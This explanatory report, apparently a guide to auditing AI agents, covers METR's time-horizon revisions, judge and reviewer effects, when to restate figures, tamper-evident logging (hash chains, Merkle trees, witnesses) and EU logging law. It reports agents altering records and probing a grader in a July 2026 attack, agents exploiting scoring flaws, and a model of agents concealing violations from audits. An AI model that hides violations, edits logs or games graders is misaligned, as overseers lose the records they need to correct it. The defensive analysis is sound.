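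When scores arrive slowly, a metric can depend heavily on the date someone read the data. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Human reviewers scored the recordings in batches, typically signing off a score about a week after the interview. The last batch contained only 35 scored recordings when someone pulled the data. None had a critical failure, so the firm's summary showed a failure rate of 0.0%. Zhang and Esposito estimated the rate in the previous batch at 2.5%. At that rate, 35 recordings would contain no failures about 41% of the time.

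### METR's time horizon

METR, one of the two organisations behind the investigation of the July attack, has publicly revised its best-known figure, the time horizon of an AI model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent itself works.

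METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or estimates the time if nobody finished. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit finds the horizon h, which is the task time at which p is 50%, and the slope β that make the observed results most likely. Each task has a weight of 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a large family of similar tasks doesn't dominate the fit.

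Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours and a slope of roughly 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts success on 82% of attempts at a one-hour task and 40% at a 24-hour task. The 80% horizon is only about 71 minutes.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By January 2026 the newest models could do most of the tasks, so METR released version 1.1. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

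| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days because estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity.

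METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major harness changes, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. For the trend since 2019, METR therefore combined old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new values for later models, and marked the old ones in the chart.

METR also tested how much of the change came from the software. It ran five models on the old tasks in Inspect, and Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 to 270 minutes. The new tasks would account for the rise from 270 to 320, although random variation between runs could explain part of either change. A company that changes two things at once should publish an intermediate value like this one, so readers can tell which change affected the result.

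The second revision corrected a mistake. METR's fitting code included a regularisation penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve crosses 50% later, so it gives a longer horizon. Little data constrains the far end of the strongest models' curves, because these models pass most of the tasks and no task is longer than 30 hours. On 3 March 2026 METR made the penalty negligible, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

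METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had been public for 11 days when it was corrected. Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* gave the original estimate as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from six to nearly 98 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports the corrected estimate as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The error was much smaller than the uncertainty METR had already published.

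The two revisions needed very different material:

| Change | What METR needed |
|---|---|
| Remove the penalty | Stored results |
| Remove 15 tasks | Stored results |
| Correct only the human time for 13 tasks | Stored results |
| Change the definition of 40 tasks | New runs, unless only the scoring was wrong and the stored output could be scored again |
| Add 73 tasks | New runs |
| Move to Inspect | New runs |

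METR can apply the corrections in the first three rows to every model whose results it kept, including models that no longer run anywhere. It can apply the other corrections only to models it can still run.

METR publishes its code and results, so outsiders can also revise its calculations. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In that fit, difficulty for the AIs barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. But the public data contain only one human time per task. As a comment on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out, that is too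 little to learn much about how uncertain those times are.

METR changed the tasks again in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The article also says the original plot showed a doubling time of four months, but the original paper gave seven. Four months is closer to the version 1.1 estimate since 2023. Printing the version next to the number makes such mix-ups less likely.

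### Model and human judges

A program can't check the answers to some of the new tasks. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A result like that depends on who the judges were, and so does the March figure, because a model decided which actions were irreversible.

Zhang and Esposito measured how much scores can change with the reviewer. From March to August 2026, the firm they studied had 2,611 recordings scored on a nine-area checklist that included delays, frozen video and conversation structure. Reviewer A scored part of every batch. Reviewer B joined on 21 May, scored about half the recordings from then on, and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's in the same batches.

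The agent was improving at about the same time, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the average adjusted for the reviewers rose by 0.102. Reviewer A's scores alone rose by 0.124, which supports the adjustment. Both reviewers could still have become more generous over time, or the agent could have been interviewing different kinds of candidates by August.

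Subtracting a fixed amount from one reviewer's scores wouldn't have solved the problem, because B was far stricter than A about delays, almost agreed with A about frozen video, and flagged fewer critical failures. The reviewers tended to agree on whether an event had happened and to disagree on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. Similarly, a judge of the March records should be more reliable on whether a person clicked "approve" than on whether an email can be undone.

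Zhang and Esposito could separate the reviewers' effect on the scores from the agent's only because both reviewers had scored recordings from the same batches. They apply the same reasoning to models, writing that "a judge version is a rater." A company replacing its classifier should therefore first run the old and new versions on the same records.

Suppose the invented company does this in 2027, and the new classifier finds 1,000 more March runs with an unapproved irreversible action, mostly deleting files that had no backup.

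| Calculation | Classifier | Unapproved runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Stored verdicts from March 2026 | 2,000 | 0.40% |
| Revised | New classifier on the March records | 3,000 | 0.60% |

Suppose the new classifier gives a rate of 0.50% for March 2027. Measured with that classifier in both years, the rate fell from 0.60%. It would seem to have risen if the company compared the 0.50% with the old classifier's earlier result of 0.40%.

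The new classifier may be wrong about some runs. If people checked a random 200 of the 1,000 additional runs and agreed with the classifier on 150, it would be right about roughly 750 of the 1,000. The rate would then be about 0.55%, provided the original 2,000 were correct and there were no runs that both classifiers missed.

The company needs to keep the classifier's input, exact version, settings and full prompt, the rule it applied, and the raw verdict it returned before a program turned that into a label. For a human judge, the company should store a pseudonym and the rubric.

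The classifier's raw score matters because the final label depends on a threshold. A classifier might return 0.55, which the company's program converts to "irreversible" because it is above 0.5. If the scores are on file, an auditor can try a threshold of 0.6 without running the classifier again. If a person later overrules the classifier, the company should keep both verdicts. METR's reviewers also rescore some runs, such as those in which an agent exploited a flaw in the scoring.

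A benchmark score can depend heavily on which tasks are judged valid. Kirgis and colleagues reanalysed τ-Bench Airline and excluded 25 of its 50 tasks, which raised the agents' average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and that more capable agents failed relatively often. Two models then read the policy, the log and the official answer, and judged whether each failure was the agent's fault. The researchers checked every task by hand and found nine in which the official answer conflicted with the policy, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with database or grading errors.

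They later discovered that researchers at Amazon had already checked the same tasks. Taking their own list as correct, they compared the others with it:

| Judge | Tasks flagged | Flagged tasks that were on the list | Listed tasks that the judge found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at Amazon | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The two human teams disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks, so part of the 40.0% reflects whose list the researchers used. The score almost doubled, from 20.8% to 40.0%, because the researchers removed half the tasks and agents had failed nearly all of those. The averages imply a score of about 1.6% on the removed tasks, since (40.0 + 1.6) / 2 = 20.8.

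The model judges also had instructions to skip any run that had passed, so they could find faults that had lowered the scores but not faults that had raised them. The exclusions may well be justified, since some of the excluded tasks marked correct actions as wrong because of a type error. But because the search was one-sided, 40.0% looks more like a correction in the agents' favour than a neutral second measurement. Kirgis and colleagues published a reason for each exclusion, so a reader who disagrees can put a task back and recalculate.

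### When to restate

A restatement is a published correction of a past figure that gives the old value, the new value and the reason. The company should decide in advance what will trigger one.

| What changed | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The code didn't follow the published rule | The query missed the renamed approval field | Correct the figure promptly |
| The records changed | 10,000 runs turned out to be tests | Correct it if the change exceeds a fixed limit |
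| The rule changed | Blanket approvals no longer count | Keep the old figure and publish a second one under the new rule |

A reasonable limit for the March figure might be 0.01 percentage points, or 50 runs. Smaller changes would go into a public log without a new headline figure. The limit should apply to the total change since publication, because five corrections of 40 runs each could otherwise shift the count by 200 without triggering a restatement.

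The new classifier could belong in the first row or the third. If the rule in force in March 2026 already covered deleted files with no backup, the old classifier missed them and the 0.40% was wrong. If the rule covered only refunds and emails, the 0.40% was right under that rule and the 0.60% measures something different. Without the text of "irreversible-actions/4", nobody in 2027 could tell which row applies.

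The notice itself can be short:

> The rate of unapproved irreversible runs for March 2026 has been corrected from 0.40% (2,000 of 500,000), published 8 April 2026, to 0.55% (about 2,750 of 500,000), published 20 September 2027. The classifier had missed deleted files with no backup, which the rule already covered. The new value is based on stored records, with a hand check of 200 runs. The relevant manifests are versions 1 and 2.

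The old value must stay visible because people may have acted on it. An insurer might have priced a policy on 0.40%, and an auditor would need that number to check the original calculation. METR does much of this well, keeping the version 1.0 values on its page alongside version 1.1, with a dated list of updates. The 3 March entry mentions the regularisation mistake but gives no values. A chart in a later post does compare every model before and after the correction. A reader who finds 14.5 hours in one article and 12 in another could easily take them for results from two separate tests. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* avoids this by giving both numbers and the reason for the change.

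### Could a company choose its own history?

One objection to frequent restatement is that a company can use it to steer its past figures towards the values it likes, misleading readers even if every published correction is accurate. Suppose its engineers find five faults in the March count, and correcting them would change it by −150, −100, +50, +100 and +200. Correcting all five gives 2,100 runs, or 0.42%. Correcting only the first two gives 1,750, or 0.35%.

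Analysts often have many such choices. METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve for Opus 4.6, and the resulting 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the public tasks, another reasonable choice, lowered the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR published the alternatives together, but a company selling a product could publish only the one it preferred.

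Limiting the company's discretion over restatement makes more sense than forbidding restatement, which would be worse because the company could then keep a flattering mistake forever. Engineers should log every suspected fault when they find it, before anyone calculates its effect on the rate. Someone outside the team that owns the metric should then decide whether the fault meets the published conditions. The log should include the faults the company decided not to correct.

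An auditor can also check whether past restatements tend to favour the company. If each restatement were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least nine out of ten favouring the company would be about 1%. Such a pattern would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove manipulation, because analysts search harder for mistakes when a number looks bad. The log of suspected faults is better evidence, provided nobody can delete an entry or backdate a manifest.

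## Making alteration of the record detectable

A company can keep a tamper-evident log, which lets an auditor detect whether someone has changed or removed an entry since the harness wrote it. The company can't prevent alteration entirely, because whoever controls the disks can delete an entry or backdate a manifest.

Suppose someone changes the status of 500 of March's 2,000 unapproved actions from "not_requested" to "approved". The rate falls to 1,500 / 500,000 = 0.30%, and the query still runs without an error. The edit could come from an outsider who broke into the servers, an administrator of the log store, an AI agent whose tools can reach the logs, or the company itself, which may prefer a lower figure.

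| Method | Alteration it exposes | Who could still alter records unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | None, but it blocks ordinary edits and deletions | Whoever controls the storage system |
| Hash chain | Edits by someone who can't rewrite the rest of the log | Anyone who can rewrite the rest |
| Forward-secure keys | Edits to records from before a break-in | The intruder, for later records; the company, if it kept the first key |
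| Signatures | Edits by anyone without the signing key | Whoever holds the key |
| Merkle tree whose root outsiders hold | Edits and deletions by anyone, including the company, after the root has left the company | Whoever controls the log before then |

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models audits of AI agents and divides the faults an auditor might look for into four classes. In the model, two of these classes leave nothing for the auditor to examine unless the log is tamper-evident. This is an argument for such logs, but it isn't evidence about real agents because the paper assumes its parameters instead of measuring them.

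### Write-once storage and hash chains

Write-once storage allows new files to be added but prevents existing ones from being changed or deleted before a set date. It protects well against an agent or an outsider with a stolen password, and against most mistakes by administrators. But many products enforce the rule in software on ordinary disks, so the protection depends on whoever has full control of the system. If the company rents the storage from a cloud provider, at least two organisations would have to take part in any alteration. The auditor still needs the provider's confirmation that the rule was in force throughout, because a file looks the same whether or not it could ever have been edited.

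A hash chain puts the evidence into the records themselves. Each record contains the hash of the one before it:

h(N) = SHA-256(record N), where record N contains h(N − 1).

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a 32-byte hash, and each record stores the hash of the record before it. If someone edits record 14 of a run, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 15. Updating the stored hash changes record 15's own hash, so it no longer matches the one stored in record 16, and so on to the end of the log.

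The company that owns the log can edit a record and rebuild the hash chain, because computing a hash requires no secret. The edit is therefore detectable only if someone outside the company saved the hash of that record, or of a later one, before the edit.

The chain is also weak at its end, because no later record holds the last one's hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited or deleted a record at ten positions in a chain of 10,000 records. The chain exposed the change at every position except the last record.

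Sharif's draft format starts a new chain for every session. If someone removed 100 whole sessions, each with an unapproved action, every remaining chain would still pass verification and the March rate would fall to 1,900 / 499,900, or 0.38%. The draft therefore puts a hash of the entire session into its closing record and advises companies to store these hashes in a separate system that only allows additions. An auditor can then look for hashes with no matching session.

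### Keys that change and keys that sign

A secret key can stop an intruder from recomputing the hashes. The logging program combines each record with the key to produce a short tag, which nobody can produce without the key. But an intruder who takes over the machine also finds the key.

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee addressed this in 1997 with a property they called forward integrity, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a complete logging scheme of this kind in 1999. In its simplest form, the program computes a new key from the old one after every record and then destroys the old one:

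K(i + 1) = H(K(i)).

Nobody can run the hash function H backwards, so the current key doesn't reveal any earlier key. Suppose an intruder takes over the March server at noon on 20 March. By then, about 1,260 of the month's 2,000 unapproved actions are on record, and the intruder can't edit them without leaving a wrong tag. The records of the other 740 come from a machine that the intruder controlled, so valid tags don't prove that those records are genuine.

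Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, point out that forward integrity assumes the logger is honest until someone breaks in. That assumption doesn't suit an audit of the company that runs the logger. Anyone who holds the first key can compute all the others, and so can check or forge any tag. The company would have to give the first key to an outsider and keep no copy, but the auditor cannot confirm that it kept none.

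With digital signatures, the company signs its log with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create one. The company can still change the log and sign the new version. However, if it gave an insurer a signed hash of the March log in April 2026 and gives the auditor a different signed hash of the same log in 2027, the two signatures together prove that it changed the log.

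A signature is reliable only if its key is secure. In May 2020, DigiCert (2020) shut down a public log of website certificates after finding that attackers might have obtained its signing key through flaws in Salt, a program for managing servers. The company didn't believe anyone had misused the key, but it advised users to get a second receipt from another log for anything signed after 2 May. In Sharif's draft, signatures are optional and use the agent's own key. A signature doesn't protect the record from an agent that can use the key freely, so a separate program should hold the key.

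### A Merkle tree with eight records

Checking a hash chain means reading every record between the one in question and a hash the auditor trusts. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until one hash remains, called the root. With eight records it looks like this:

```
                     root8
              /                 \
         h1234                   h5678
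        /      \                /      \
     h12        h34          h56        h78
    /   \      /   \        /   \      /   \
  h1    h2   h3    h4     h5    h6   h7    h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of record 3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined together, and so on. A change to any record changes the root.

Suppose record 3 is the €84.50 refund, and the auditor has held root8 since April 2026. The company hands over the record and an **inclusion proof** of three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then

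1. hashes record 3 to get h3;
2. hashes h3 with h4 to get h34;
3. hashes h12 with h34 to get h1234;
4. hashes h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with root8.

If they match, the record is the one that was in the log when the company handed over the root. The auditor hasn't seen any of the other seven records.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each added level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. For 500,000 records, such as one summary record for each March run, the proof needs at most 19 hashes, because 2¹⁹ is 524,288. At 32 bytes each, that is 608 bytes. For all ten million event records of the month, it would need at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

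Crosby and Wallach compared the two structures on a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log could take 800 megabytes of data from a hash chain, but only three kilobytes from their tree. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when another machine did the signing. The March agents averaged fewer than four records a second.

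A **consistency proof** shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the log above gains four more records, 9 to 12, whose combined hash is h9–12. The new root is

root12 = H(root8, h9–12).

The company sends h9–12, and the auditor checks that combining it with the old root gives root12. One hash is enough because the old log fills a complete half of the new tree. Otherwise, the proof is a little longer. For growth from six records to eight, it consists of h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor rebuilds the old root from the first two and the new root from all three, which shows that the first six records are the same in both logs.

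To confirm the 0.40%, the auditor has to take all ten million records, rebuild the root and compare it with the one from April 2026. Inclusion proofs for the 2,000 unapproved actions would not be enough, because the company could leave other unapproved actions off the list. The full set of records is 10 gigabytes, which would take about seven seconds to process at 1.42 gigabytes a second, the speed one of the 2026 designs described below reached on a single core. Inclusion proofs are more useful to people who should see only a few records, such as a customer who disputes one refund.

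### One record with two hashes

A hash depends on the exact bytes of a record, and software can write the same content in different ways. These two lines describe the same refund but have unrelated hashes:

```json
{"amount": 84.50, "currency": "EUR"}
{"currency":"EUR","amount":84.5}
```

If the company moved its archive to a new database that returned the fields in a different order, every hash check would fail in September 2027, even though nobody had altered the records' contents.

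Canonical encoding prevents this by allowing only one way to write each record. RFC 8785 is an internet specification that defines such an encoding for JSON, the text format used above. It sorts the fields by name, removes the spaces between them and sets a single format for numbers. Both lines become {"amount":84.5,"currency":"EUR"} before hashing. Sharif's draft allows only this encoding. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a binary format with similar rules because they consider JSON too error-prone.

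Some differences remain after RFC 8785 conversion. It leaves text unchanged, so the name "José" has two possible hashes, depending on whether "é" is stored as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. It can also round very large numbers, so identifiers and amounts are better stored as text, as "84.50" is in the refund record. It is safest to keep the exact bytes that the harness hashed alongside any converted copy.

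### Different logs for different readers

A company could keep two complete logs of March, one with 2,000 unapproved actions for its auditor and one with 1,500 for its insurer. Each would have a valid chain, a valid tree and valid signatures, so someone would have to compare the two logs to detect the fault. Similarly, an auditor could not tell from the log alone that it was cut off on 30 March, because it would still be a valid log of the first 30 days.

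The usual remedy is to make sure everyone sees the same root. A log operator can regularly publish a tree head, which is a signed statement of the log's size and root. Two heads with the same size but different roots prove that the operator has shown two versions of the log. A published head for ten million records also shows that any later copy with only 9.7 million is missing records.

**Timestamps** come from an outside authority that signs a hash together with the time. They prove that a root existed by a certain date, which prevents backdating. Timestamps alone don't reveal that a company has two versions of the record, because it could have both roots stamped on the same day.

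A **witness** is an independent organisation that keeps a copy of the last tree head it signed. Before signing a new one, it asks for a consistency proof, and it signs only if the proof shows that the log's existing entries are unchanged and any new ones were added at the end. Suppose the auditor accepts only heads signed by at least two of three named witnesses. Any two pairs of these witnesses share a member, so the company could get two conflicting versions of the log accepted only if at least one witness broke the rules.

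The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162) specifies a version in which anyone can check both the companies that issue certificates and the logs themselves. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

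None of this works unless somebody checks the log. Crosby and Wallach argue that if an operator knows nobody will audit a new entry, the log isn't tamper-evident, whatever its data structure. Their design requires at least one honest auditor and clients that pass on each signed root as soon as they receive it. The auditor of the March figure arrives eighteen months later, so the company should choose its witnesses before March begins.

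### The gap between anchors

Anchoring means depositing a root somewhere the company can't change it, such as with a witness or on a public blockchain. Anything recorded since the last anchor can still be altered. The table shows how much of the March log could be altered just before the next anchor if the runs were spread evenly. Its prices are for blockchain anchoring, which Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated would cost about $6.89 per anchor on Ethereum and a quarter of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it.

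| Anchor every | Records exposed | Unapproved actions exposed | March cost, cheaper network | March cost, Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | 224 | 0.04 | $102 | $307,000 |
| Hour | 13,400 | 2.7 | $1.71 | $5,100 |
| Day | 323,000 | 65 | $0.07 | $213 |
| Month | 10,000,000 | 2,000 | Under one cent | $7 |

With daily anchors, someone who took over the log just before midnight could hide about 65 unapproved actions and bring the rate down to 0.39%. With hourly anchors, they could hide about three, which wouldn't change the published figure, so hourly is probably enough for a rate. Before a single high-stakes action, such as a transfer of a million euros, the harness can wait until a witness has signed the record of the request.

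These windows apply to someone who takes over a log that had not been falsified until then. They also hold only if the anchors arrive on time. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that an operator could delay them, so somebody outside the company has to notice when one is late.

### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anchoring there has one advantage over witnesses, which is that the parties don't have to agree on a witness in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a dispute between two companies whose agents delegated work to each other, where neither company trusts the other's log or choice of witness. Anyone who holds the disputed record and its proof can check them against the public root, even if the company that wrote the log has gone out of business.

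Bindschaedler and colleagues support this case for the blockchain only by argument. They compared five kinds of anchoring, but their experiments included no timestamp authority, transparency log or witnesses. They concede that write-once storage and a hash chain are enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or a timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler for companies that have already agreed on an auditor.

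The blockchain also holds only the roots. If the company loses the March records, the anchor proves that a log existed but not what it contained. The auditor also has to know which blockchain account belonged to the company, because a root from an unknown account proves nothing. For the March figure, two or three witnesses chosen in advance would serve the same purpose. A company that expects a dispute with strangers could add a daily anchor for a few cents a month.

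### One flipped bit in Yeti 2022

Tamper-evident logs can fail without any tampering. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, describes a failure in a Certificate Transparency log named Yeti 2022. On 30 June 2021, a monitoring program alerted its developer that the root it had calculated from the log's first 65,569,149 entries differed from the one the log's operator had signed.

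Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was missing from the tree. He then flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn, and one of the flips produced a hash that was in the tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed that bit before the operator signed the root.

The operator, DigiCert, couldn't repair the log because finding a different certificate that matched the damaged hash was computationally infeasible. It couldn't sign a corrected root either, because monitors treat two different roots for the same log size as proof of cheating. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, O'Brien (2021) announced that Chrome would stop relying on the log and stressed that there was no evidence of fault by DigiCert.

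Web users noticed nothing, because browsers require receipts from more than one log. Ayer lists seven earlier log failures that had equally little effect. Logs still fail. Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, reported another log with unrecoverable errors in July 2025. Damage to the stored entries can be easier to repair than damage to the tree. The operators of the Oak 2022 log found 370 corrupted entries in March 2022 and retrieved the correct data from Google's copy, according to their incident report, *Oak 2022* (2022).

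An auditor of agent records can be more lenient than a browser. If one hash in the March tree were damaged in the same way, every other record would still have a valid inclusion proof that used the damaged hash. The auditor would report one record as unverified, which could change the rate by at most 0.0002 percentage points. The company can avoid the problem by having a second machine rebuild each root from the stored records before anyone signs it.

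### Designs for agents in 2026

Two systems published in 2026 combine these parts, and their developers measured what they cost.

Agent Flight Recorder, the system by Bindschaedler and colleagues, writes a record for each agent action, with separate fields for what the model proposed, which policy applied, who approved it, what ran and what changed. It chains the records, builds a tree over every 100 of them, and links each tree's root M to the previous batch:

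R(t) = H(M(t), R(t − 1)).

Only R(t) goes to the blockchain. If someone deleted a whole batch, the next batch would refer to a value that no surviving batch produced.

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that records the state of a company's services for AI agents to read when something breaks. It doesn't record what the agents did, but its method of protecting records would work for that too. The system signs batches of 256 records, links each batch to the one before, and deposits the latest root and record number with an independent party.

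| | Agent Flight Recorder | Agent-Native Telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per record | 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain logging | 0.266 microseconds |
| Added storage per record | 240 bytes | 0.672 bytes |
| Added storage for March | 2.4 gigabytes | 6.7 megabytes |
| Alterations detected | All, at ten positions for each of four kinds | 500 of 500 |

The system in the Agent Flight Recorder paper adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per record compared with plain logging. The 48 microseconds and 512 bytes that the abstract describes as additions are totals. Only 36 of the 240 added bytes come from the chain, the trees and the anchors, and the rest come from recording more detail. For a March run with 20 records, the extra time would be about half a millisecond. Every hundredth record takes around 30 milliseconds because the program signs an anchor, though it could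 do this in the background.

Changing a record changes its hash, so the perfect detection scores mainly show that the program has no serious bugs. The low overhead is more informative because it removes the most common excuse for leaving a log unprotected.

He and Yu also prove that an empty search result can be trusted under certain conditions, which matters for the March figure because it counts actions with no approval on record. All signatures must be valid, the chain must be unbroken, no record number may be missing, the schema must be known, and the last number must match the one held by the independent party. If a search of such a log finds no approval, the approval service never sent one that the log accepted. In 30 trials in which they cut network connections, their program reported a gap or a missing end every time, so an auditor would know to count those cases as unknown.

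In the design from the IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group, a company signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. Anyone with the statement and the receipt can check them later without contacting the service. SCITT defines the roles and formats but not the software, so its cost depends on who runs the service.

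This would suit the manifest for the 0.40% figure. If the company registered it with a third-party service on 8 April 2026, nobody could later claim that a different definition of "irreversible" was in force that day.

### False records and missing records

A tamper-evident log preserves false records, such as the false tool records from July 2026, as faithfully as true ones. An event that nobody recorded leaves no trace in the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system protects only what reaches the recorder and does not aim for completeness. They suggest running the gateway for tool calls on special hardware that can prove which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the company hadn't replaced the recorder with a version that skips some calls. They haven't built this, and it would still miss actions that bypass the gateway. Independent recording is the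 better remedy for both false records and missing ones.

### When more audits lead to more concealment

A company with weak records can't always make up for them by auditing its agents more often. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to show why.

In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one that brings some gain, such as a higher score. An agent that chooses the unauthorised action also chooses how much effort to put into hiding it. The provider audits at random and penalises the violations it finds. Because the provider writes the agent's training objective, it can set the penalty as high as it likes.

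An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. An agent loses 10 points if an audit finds a violation, and an audit always finds one that the agent hasn't hidden. If the agent hides the violation, it loses 3 points for doing so, but the chance that an audit finds the violation falls to 10%.

| Share of runs audited | Expected loss without hiding | Expected loss with hiding | What a violating agent does | Violations caught |
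|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 3 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 3.2 | Doesn't hide | 20% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 3 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 | Hides | 5% |

More auditing deters agents that stood to gain between 2 and 3.5 points from a violation. But agents with more to gain still commit violations and start hiding them, so the share of violations caught falls from 20% to 5%. Suppose instead that the log is out of the agent's reach, so that hiding a violation only lowers the chance that an audit discovers it to 90%. At the 50% audit rate, the agent's expected loss would be 7.5 points if it hid the violation and 5 points if it didn't. The agent would then have no reason to hide, only gains above 5 points would make a violation worthwhile, and audits would catch half of the violations that remain.

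Gans and Holden prove that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold:

- The evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it.
- The agent can't find out in advance whether it will face an audit.
- The provider can raise the penalty beyond the loss of the task's reward.

A higher penalty can't replace surviving evidence. If the agent in the example could erase everything for 3 points, it would expect to lose only 3 points whether the penalty was 10 or 10,000, so a violation that gained 4 would still leave it 1 point ahead. The provider would then have to increase what the agent loses by hiding violations or reduce what it gains from them, for instance by giving credit to an agent that stops and reports that it can't do the task.

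Secrecy about the audits matters most when they are rare. If an agent can easily learn that nobody will check a particular run, a severe penalty on the few audited runs will not deter it. Gans and Holden show that in this case no penalty can lower the minimum audit rate.

The paper applies the model to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and finds that only the condition on evidence was met. The main violation remained visible despite the agents' observed attempts to alter records. The other two conditions failed. The agents expected disqualification at worst, so they could lose only the credit for the task, and most of the tasks they discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The grader was also fixed in advance, so the agents had reason to find out how it worked.

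The model is a theory of incentives. In *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, Nordqvist (2026) notes that nobody has tested the model's proposed controls in a working company. The model's weakest assumption is probably that agents respond to penalties as calculated. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty written into the training objective may not change what the agent prefers.

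The warning still applies to the published rate. Suppose the invented company doubles its audits in 2027 and the rate of unapproved actions falls from 0.40% to 0.25%. The agents may be behaving better, or they may be hiding more. If the payment system's log shows the same fall in unapproved refunds, the improvement in refunds is probably real. If that log shows as many unapproved refunds as before, the agents have only changed what reaches the harness log.

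## Retention, deletion and privacy

A tamper-evident log is meant to keep every entry. But the March entries contain customers' names, orders and letters, and some customers will ask the company to delete this information. The company or its model provider may also delete other records without being asked, once no law or contract requires keeping them.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has detailed logging rules only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. They must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the developer's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*).

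The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, somebody has to determine which fields are relevant. The article doesn't mention approvals or tool arguments.

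Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 19 sets the same minimum for developers, according to the Future of Life Institute. If a supplier hosts the agent, the deployer may control very few of its logs, so the contract should specify which party keeps which logs.

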